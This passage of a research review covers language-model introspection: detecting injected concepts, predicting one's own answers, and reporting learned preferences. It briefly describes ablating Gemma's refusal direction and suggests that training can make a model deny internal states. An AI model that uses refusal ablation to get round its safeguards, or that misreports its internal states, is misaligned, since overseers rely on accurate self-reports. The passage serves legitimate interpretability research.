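### Detecting a change without identifying it

Models sometimes report that something has changed but name the wrong concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) studied these cases in two open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, using 821 concepts. Qwen reported an injection in up to 54% of its coherent answers, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 14%. Neither model reported an injection in the control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

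"Apple" was the most common wrong answer from both models, making up 75% of Qwen's wrong answers and 21% of Llama's. Wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever the injected concept was. If the models had partial information about the concept, their wrong answers would probably be related to it, such as "river" for "ocean".

Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

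- Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to say the injected word before the question. This raised correct naming more than detection at every layer, and it caused no false alarms when they injected nothing.
- When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, Qwen detected it about as often, but mentioned the concept less often if the injection was at a middle or late layer.
- Qwen gave its wrong guesses about 12 words into the answer. Correct names came later, after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

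Some researchers conclude that the models detect a change in their activations through a signal that carries little or no information about the injected concept. The models then name the right concept only when continued injection pushes the word for it into their answers.

A language model's reports of concepts injected into its activations are an example of a lossy self-model. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection, and that the model reports 54% of the injections with no false alarms. Its yes-or-no answer carries about 0.34 bits of information about whether an injection took place. Identifying which of 821 equally likely concepts was injected would take 9.7 bits.

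Part of the detection rate may come from a tendency to answer yes to this kind of question. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it also answered yes on 29% of coherent trials when asked whether it felt as though it had hands, and on 16% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the layers Lederman and Mahowald considered most reliable, Qwen answered yes more often when asked about an injection into itself than when asked the control questions. At many other layers, it was just as likely to say that another model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself.

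In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected one of nine concepts into the earlier context of a Qwen model with 32 billion weights. The model's answers carried 0.61 bits of information about which concept was injected, or 1.05 bits if the model had first read a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Identifying one of nine equally likely concepts takes 3.17 bits, so the higher figure is about a third of the total. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an injection can make a word more likely without the model recognising that the concept was injected. The measurement therefore shows that information about the concept reaches the answer, but not that it gets there through introspection.

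### How a network could lose the concept

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced part of the circuit that detects injections in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google with 62 layers. Features in the layers just after the injection, called "evidence carriers", respond more strongly as the injection gets stronger. These features suppress others in later layers, called "gates", that otherwise make the model answer no.

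Different concepts activate different evidence carriers, but these carriers suppress largely the same gates. A later layer that reads only the gates can therefore detect a change but not identify the concept. The model uses mostly separate mechanisms in later layers to name the concept.

The model's detector responds to changes along many directions, and along some of them it responds both ways. Macar and colleagues showed this by taking pairs of concepts, A and B, that the model detected well, and injecting the vector differences A − B and B − A. Under the simpler theory that some concept vectors happen to point in a single direction that makes the model output "yes", these two could not both work, because they are opposites. Both worked for 23% of the pairs.

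### Whether the report is about an injection

A detector can flag unusual activations without representing them as the model's own. Singh and colleagues give the example of a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is longer than some threshold. This rule could detect injections reliably without any self-model.

Researchers tested whether models could distinguish an injection into their activations from an unusual prompt. In some trials, they left the activations unchanged but told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and had to mention it in every response. When Gemma 3 27B could choose only between "injection" and "no injection", it claimed an injection on 48% of these trials, 11% of the trials with a real injection, and none of the ordinary control trials.

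When given a third answer option for manipulated prompts, none of the models reliably distinguished them from real injections. Llama 3.1 70B performed near chance with one wording. With another, it classified 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as manipulated prompts. But it classified only 17% of manipulated prompts as injections, so its answers with this wording contained some information about the source.

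The choice of layer may also have made the two conditions hard to distinguish. Singh and colleagues injected at the layer where each model detected injections best, which was layer 2 for Llama 3.1 70B. A change that early is close to a change in the input. Lindsey's best results with Opus 4.1 came from injections about two-thirds of the way through the model. Nobody outside Anthropic can repeat the three-way test on that model's activations.

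### Whether poor reports show a capacity limit

The table collects results from the injection studies. A dash means that the figure is not comparable or not available.

| Study | Model and condition | Reports an injection | Also names the concept | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | – | about 20% | 0 of 100 |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B, range across layers | 4–54% | 1–14% | 0 of 30 |
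| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B, range across layers | 4–32% | 1–13% | 0 of 50 |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 11% | 5% | 0% |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B, refusal direction removed | 64% | 24% | 7% |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B | 0.3% | – | – |
| Pearson-Vogel and colleagues | Qwen 32B, after reading about introspection | 40% | – | 0.6% higher |
| Singh and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 36% | – | 20% |
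| Singh and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 72B | 0% | – | 0% |

The rates are not strictly comparable, because the studies used different prompts, strengths and rules for counting an answer. But several changed sharply within a single model, whose width was fixed. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues raised detection from 0.3% to 40% by adding a document to the prompt. Even without the document, they found clear signs of the injection in the residual stream, though these signs weakened in the last layers. Lederman and Mahowald found that when their models answered no, the middle layers often favoured yes over no 10 to 1,000 times as much as without an injection.

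Two experiments by Macar and colleagues are especially hard to reconcile with a capacity limit. In the first, they removed the direction in Gemma's activations that leads it to refuse requests. This left the activations with one fewer dimension, yet detection of injected concepts rose nearly sixfold. They suspect that training a model to deny having thoughts also makes it deny detecting injections. In the second, they trained one constant vector and added it to the model's activations. Detection of concepts not used in training rose by 75 percentage points, without a meaningful increase in false alarms. The added vector is the same on every trial, so it cannot carry information about the injection and must have helped the model report information that was already there.

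A model's ability to detect injections also depends on the kind of training it has had. The base version of Gemma, trained only to predict text, claimed an injection on about 40% of trials whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues also tested successive training stages of another open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. After it was trained to imitate example answers, it claimed injections more often when there were none. It first told the two cases apart after preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Preference training on randomly shuffled pairs did not produce this ability.

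Researchers can also train models to detect injected concepts. In *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025), a model with 7 billion weights learned to detect and name concepts briefly injected into its activations, including concepts that were not in its training. Singh and colleagues report that Rivera and Africa trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights to detect 95.5% of injections with no false alarms. Such training may create a new detector instead of revealing an existing one, but either way the detector fits in the residual stream without widening it.

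### Information present but not reported

In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) compared the information in a model's activations with its answers over the course of training. They gave OLMo 3 32B a prompt with nine numbered sentences, added a vector to every token of one sentence as the model read it, and asked the model which sentence they had altered. Every answer is a number from 1 to 9, which avoids the bias toward yes. They also trained a linear probe to find the altered sentence from the activations at the last token, where the model gives its answer.

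They tracked one setting through training, with an injection at the first layer that was four times as long as a typical activation vector.

| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | – |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

After 8.4 billion tokens of training, the final token's stream contained nearly all the information needed to answer, but the model still did no better than chance (11.1%). Later training raised its accuracy to 89.6% with the stream's width unchanged at 5,120. The model therefore failed at this task early on because it needed more training, not because the stream was too narrow.

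The comparison between probe and model is not quite fair, because the probe was trained on 288 labelled trials and the model got no examples. Rubin and colleagues also chose this setting partly because the finished model answered best there. When they injected at layer 6 instead, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%.

A network with random weights cannot have learned to monitor itself, yet its activations contain a trace of the altered sentence. In a separate test with no question in the prompt, Rubin and colleagues could still detect the trace in random networks 256 tokens after the list. Attention carries it forward with the rest of the earlier text. Detecting the trace with a probe therefore doesn't show that the model uses it to answer.

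Such large injections are also easy to detect. A random vector is nearly perpendicular to the activation it changes, so adding one four times as long as the activation makes the result about 4.1 times as long as the original. Most facts about a network's ordinary processing leave a much fainter trace. Rubin and colleagues therefore warn that a model that can find an altered sentence may not be able to explain its own reasoning.

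Some failures to detect an injected vector may occur because the information cannot reach the layers that would detect it, a problem that a wider residual stream would not fix. In Gemma, the MLP layers that matter most for detection lie about 70% of the way through the network, so they cannot respond to a vector injected after them while processing the same token. Lindsey found that with injections at late layers, a model would sometimes deny detecting anything, write the injected word by accident, and only then report an injection. The information had to pass through the text before the model could use it.

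These tests all require far less information than the stream can hold. Naming one of 821 concepts takes 9.7 bits and choosing one of nine sentences takes 3.2, while Kuratov and colleagues got a single vector to supply an estimated 6,300 bits of text. A model's failure to report a few bits is therefore poor evidence that its stream is full. The stream's capacity is limited, but these studies don't show that the limit causes the failures.

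### An experiment that could find a capacity limit

To find a capacity limit, researchers would have to have a model track many independent changes at once. For example, they could number $n$ perpendicular directions and, on every trial, randomly push the activation of one token slightly up or down along each. They would ask only afterwards which way they had pushed it along one of the directions, such as direction 37. The text would give no clue to the answer. Because the question could be about any direction, the model would have to keep information about all of them.

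Let $D$ be the largest $n$ for which a model answers at least 90% of such questions correctly after training on the task. A standard result in information theory says that a message from which a reader can recover any one of $n$ random bits with 90% accuracy must carry at least

$$n\,(1 - H(0.9)) \approx 0.53\,n$$

bits, where $H(0.9) \approx 0.47$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with a 90% chance. If $D$ were 1,000, the model would have to be passing at least 530 bits about its own activations from the altered token to the answer.

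The possible causes of poor reports predict different changes in $D$:

- If the model lacks training, $D$ should keep rising with more training at the same width.
- If it lacks a path, training should help little, even though a probe can read the changes at the altered token. Adding a connection from that layer to the layers that produce the answer should raise $D$ without any increase in width.
- If it lacks capacity, $D$ should level off however long training lasts, and should level off higher in a wider stream. It should also fall when the model has to do a harder task at the same time.

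Superposition theory suggests how fast $D$ should rise in the last case. With a linear readout and random directions, interference from $k$ active features scales as $\sqrt{k/m}$, so doubling the width $m$ would allow about twice as many simultaneous reports with the same error.

Comparing released models of different widths would not isolate the effect of width, since the models also differ in depth, data and training method. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are almost the same size, yet Llama reported many injections in the two-option test and Qwen reported almost none. A better-controlled experiment would train copies of one model that differed only in how many dimensions the stream could use at a single layer. Rubin and colleagues have varied training at a fixed width, but none of these studies varied width alone.

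## Experiments on whether models can predict and explain their own behaviour

A language model that reports its activations badly might still have learned how it tends to behave. Researchers can test this by comparing its predictions of its own answers with the answers it actually gives. But a correct prediction need not come from self-knowledge, since another model might have made the same prediction.

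### Comparing a model with an outside predictor

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, addressed this by training two models to predict the same one. With Llama 3.1 70B as the target, the experiment had four steps:

1. They fine-tuned Llama on about 30,000 hypothetical questions about its own answers. For example, they gave it the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of its completion would be.
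2. They recorded the fine-tuned Llama's answers, because the fine-tuning had slightly changed its behaviour.
3. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same number and mix of questions about those answers.
4. They tested both models on types of prompt that neither had seen in this training, such as sequences of animals.

The questions were about a property of the answer because a model asked for the answer itself could ignore the hypothetical wording and respond to the prompt. Neither model could reason in writing first. The prediction and the answer came from separate runs, so the prediction could not change the answer the way it does in a contrarian network.

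| Behaviour to predict | Model predicting itself | Other model, trained on the same behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, short answers | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o, short answers | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Llama 3.1 70B, changing its answer under pressure | 74.5% | 76.5% (GPT-4o) |

For short answers, each model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. GPT-3.5's advantage at predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

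The last row shows why the outside predictor is needed. Llama and GPT-4o were both far above the 50% baseline at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a challenge such as "Are you sure?", but Llama was no more accurate than GPT-4o. Llama had learned something true about itself that GPT-4o could learn equally well from examples.

### How a model might predict its own answer

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model simulates its answer within a single forward pass. For the prompt "Near the summits of Mount", the middle layers might produce "Fuji" as the likely next word, and later layers might extract its second letter, "u". They did not test this mechanism directly.

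This kind of self-simulation would not require a second copy of the network, because the layers that normally produce the answer would also produce the prediction. "Fuji" would then be a very small self-model, because it would represent what the network would answer and later layers would use it that way. It would cover one answer and last for one forward pass.

This would explain why the training failed for longer outputs. When asked to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of the main character in a story they would write, or the length of a response, models did no better than guessing the most common answer. Writing a story takes hundreds of forward passes, so a model could predict the story's main character in one pass only if it had a shortcut.

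The skill also did not generalize far. On a wider set of questions about models' knowledge of themselves, the trained models improved consistently only at predicting their own tokens, a task much like the training. They did not clearly improve at coordinating with copies of themselves.

### Whether similarity explains the advantage

Llama and GPT-4o learned from different data, so they differ in which answers they rate as likely. Llama's prediction of what any model would say may therefore be closer to Llama's own answer than GPT-4o's prediction is. Llama would then predict its own answers better than GPT-4o does, even without special access to itself.

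Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this by including models that are nearly identical. They tested 21 open models, some of which differed only in their random starting weights, and did not fine-tune them. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they measured a model's preference from the probabilities it gives to the two sentences:

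$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2).$$

They also asked the model which sentence was better English, and measured how strongly it favoured one reply over the other. They calculated how well model A's replies matched A's own probabilities and those of every other model B. If A has privileged access, its replies should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a nearly identical model.

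Model A's replies matched the probabilities of models from the same family about as well as its own, and matched only those of unrelated models significantly worse. Song and colleagues reached the same conclusion about word prediction. The models judged grammar well whether measured by their replies or their probabilities, so they had not simply misunderstood the prompts.

This result is weaker evidence against Binder and colleagues than it first appears. The models Binder and colleagues used were also poor at self-prediction before fine-tuning, so the two studies agree about models that have not been trained to predict themselves. Song and colleagues asked which sentence was better English, not which one the model was more likely to write. A model that answers the question as asked should rely on what it has learned about English, even where its own probabilities favour the other sentence.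 The only models with different starting weights were OLMo-2 models with 7 or 13 billion weights, which may be too small to show the effect.

Binder and colleagues also compared two versions of the same model. They took the GPT-4o that they had trained to predict its own behaviour and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without any questions about what it would answer. On new prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched its new answers 35.4% of the time and its old ones 21.7% of the time. Because the two versions are very similar, this is better evidence of introspective access than the comparison between Llama and GPT-4o.

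A stricter test would be to train two nearly identical models to predict their own answers, then test them only on prompts where their answers differ. If similarity between the predictor and its target fully explains success at self-prediction, each model's predictions should match the other's answers as often as its own.

### Introspect-Bench

Naphade and colleagues tested self-prediction without fine-tuning in Introspect-Bench, a set of four tasks. The model predicts a particular word of its answer, predicts what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning in writing, identifies which of several similar prompts produced one of its answers, and writes clues from which a fresh copy of itself can guess a secret word. On average, a model did better on tasks about its own behaviour than other models did (p = 0.021).

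That conflicts with Song and colleagues' findings, but Naphade and colleagues compared against an average over other models and did not control for similarity. Some of the tasks are also too easy to show much. A model can predict the first word of its answer by starting to answer, and every model scored above 90% on the clue task.

The ethical dilemmas are a better test, because written reasoning can change a model's decision. Naphade and colleagues generated 750 dilemmas and kept the 196 on which three other models disagreed most. They asked GPT-5.2 to give, as probabilities, its immediate decision, a prediction of its decision after reasoning, and its actual decision after reasoning. The prediction was closer to the reasoned decision than the immediate decision was.

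They take this as definitive evidence that models have access to their long-term behaviour, but the result could also come from caution. Suppose reasoning usually leads to probabilities near 60/40 and immediate decisions are near 90/10. A model that replies 65/35 whenever it is asked for a prediction would then look introspective, even though its prediction ignores the particular dilemma. Shuffling the predictions among dilemmas would test this, since only predictions informed by the dilemma would score worse after shuffling.

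### Reporting the reasons for a decision

Predicting a choice is different from knowing the reasons for it. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) devised a way to test the reasons a model reports by comparing them with known reasons. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated and extended this test.

They invented 100 characters and gave each one random preferences about a type of object. For example, "Gregor Samsa" might choose between washing machines that differ in noise, price and three other attributes. His score for a machine $x$ is

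$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i\, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}},$$

where $x_i$ is the value of attribute $i$, the fraction rescales it to lie between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is a weight between −100 and 100. The model learned only from examples of the character's choices and never saw the weights. In a separate conversation, it had to state how heavily it weighted each attribute. Because the weights were random, common sense about washing machines would not help.

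A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned to make good choices before it could accurately report its reasons. After 1,000 training steps, the weights implied by its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the true weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it reported. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. The model therefore learned to report accurately from training on choices alone. Atkinson and colleagues add that, in the original study, training on reports made the reports more accurate still.

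The cause seems to be where the network stores the preferences. Atkinson and colleagues trained adapters, small sets of added weights, and removed them layer by layer. The preferences were five or six layers earlier in the model that reported them accurately than in the one that didn't. When they trained all 40 layers of a 14-billion-weight model, it learned to choose well but reported its preferences badly. It reported them much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. Fewer trainable weights gave better reports, so the original problem was access to the preferences rather than a lack of capacity. Preferences stored in late layers may come too late for the layers that put them into words to use them.

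To test whether the models' reports and choices had the same internal causes, the researchers trained 32 pairs of models on new characters. Both models in a pair chose well, but only one reported accurately. The researchers scored how much each added weight contributed to choosing and to reporting. The average similarity between the two sets of scores was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. When only the weights that mattered most for one task were switched on, restoring the other task took 8 to 12 times fewer weight matrices in the accurate reporters than in the inaccurate ones.

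This is the best evidence among these studies that a report about behaviour can share a cause with that behaviour. The skill carried over from choosing to reporting, and to characters added later, although the models had to learn each new character's choices. But the preferences always followed the same simple formula with five attributes. The similarity scores of accurate and inaccurate reporters also overlapped, so a model with a low score might be reporting correctly for some unrelated reason.

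### Training models to explain themselves

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, a November 2025 paper by Li, Guo and colleagues, compares models' explanations of themselves with explanations of them by other models. According to Atkinson and colleagues' summary, a model needs significantly less training data to learn to explain itself than to explain another model.

If a model needs less data than an outsider to explain its own behaviour, that is weaker evidence of privileged access than an accuracy gap that more data cannot close. The advantage could reflect only the architectural head start that *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes. The model's explanations could still depend on its internal state, but an outsider with enough data might learn the same facts.

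*Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a design that makes this dependence easier to check. It starts with many fine-tuned versions of one base model, with weights

$$\theta_i = \theta_0 + \tau_i,$$

where $\theta_0$ is the base model's weights and $\tau_i$ is the change from fine-tuning. Researchers then train a single adapter that, when added to any version, should make it describe how fine-tuning changed its behaviour. They test the adapter on versions left out of its training. The question and the adapter are the same each time, so if different versions give different correct answers, the difference must come from $\tau_i$. The adapter may still work only for changes that resemble those in its training.

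### Introspection fine-tuning of small models

Hahami, Sinha and Jain (2026), in *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, trained small Llama models to say which of ten sentences had a concept vector added to its activations. They varied the layer and strength of this injection and tested the models on concepts left out of training. They also tested whether the models could say which of two sentences had received the stronger injection, a task the models had not been trained on. The table shows averages over layers and strengths.

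| Model | Finding the sentence, before → after | Comparing strengths, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 9.6% → 60.6% | 30.2% → 47.8% |
| Llama 3B | 14.4% → 34.7% | 41.6% → 42.5% |
| Llama 8B | 16.8% → 28.3% | 44.1% → 48.1% |
| Chance | 10% | 50% |

The answers on the trained task must have depended on the activations, because the ten sentences stayed the same while the injection moved from one to another. The training reduced general ability only slightly. The 1B model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 49.1% to 46.7%.

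Hahami and colleagues claim that the skill generalises to comparing the strengths of injections. Their best figure for this is 52.2%, from a 1B model that they also trained to name the concept. This is barely above chance, because each pair of sentences appeared twice with the strengths swapped, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 50%. The untrained model's score of 30.2% is a misleading baseline, because that model usually chose the weaker injection, and reversing its answers would have given 69.8%. On average, training removed a consistent error without teaching the model to compare strengths. The trained model did reach 100% at its best combination of layer and strengths, so it may have learned the comparison in some conditions.

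When the 1B model was trained on random noise instead of concept vectors, its accuracy at finding the sentence rose only to 14.9%. This suggests the model learned to detect concept-like changes to its activations, not just any change. Hahami and colleagues leave open whether the skill helps with anything that happens without an injection, such as an internal conflict caused by an ambiguous prompt.

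### Networks that become easier to predict

A network can also get better at predicting itself by becoming more predictable. This may have happened in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, a 2024 study by Premakumar and colleagues in which networks became simpler when they were trained to predict their own internal states as an extra task.

Let $h$ be the activations to predict and $\hat{h}$ the network's prediction of them. Training then minimises a combined loss,

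$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of self-prediction. If training can adjust the weights that produce $h$ as well as those that produce $\hat{h}$, it can reduce the second term by changing either one.

Suppose four independent activations have variances of 16, 4, 1 and 0.25, and the self-model has room for only one number. It does best by recording the first activation, which captures 75% of the total variance. If the network learns to do its task with a tenth of the variance in the other three, the same self-model captures 97%, because the activations it leaves out vary less.

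Shrinking all the activations would reduce the error too, but the self-model would still capture 75% of the variance. Researchers should therefore report the share of variance a self-model captures as well as its error.

A network trained to predict its own activations may become simpler because it is predicting itself or because of the extra work. One way to separate these effects is to train the network to predict the activations of a frozen copy instead. The extra work is similar, but the network cannot make the copy easier to predict. If the network still became simpler, the extra work would be responsible.

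The same effect may explain why Farrell and colleagues' networks were easier for others to read after learning to predict their own attention. Binder and colleagues considered this explanation for their language models and selected prompts so that answers were about equally varied before and after training. The results held. Greater predictability would also have helped GPT-4o, which learned from answers Llama gave after its training, so greater predictability can't easily explain why Llama kept an advantage.

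### How much of a system these tests cover

Training can add particular summaries to a network's self-model. But the researchers choose the questions, and a high score doesn't measure how much of the network the self-model covers. Binder and colleagues tested models on new prompts but asked about the same properties as in training, such as the second character of the answer. The models often did poorly on other properties.

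The preference reports show how large the difference can be. If we treat the preference weights as Gaussian, a correlation of 0.83 corresponds to about 0.84 bits of information per weight, or about 4 bits per character. Accurate reports about all 100 characters therefore contain roughly 420 bits about the model's preferences. At the memorisation rate of 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 32 billion parameters can store about 115 billion bits, so the reports contain about four billionths of that amount.

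To measure coverage, researchers would have to define a set of facts about the network and choose questions from it at random after training. The set could be very large, because 1,000 random questions give a margin of error of about three percentage points whatever its size. A network might score well on questions like "which of these two requests would you refuse?" and no better than chance on questions like "is this bit of this weight a 1?"
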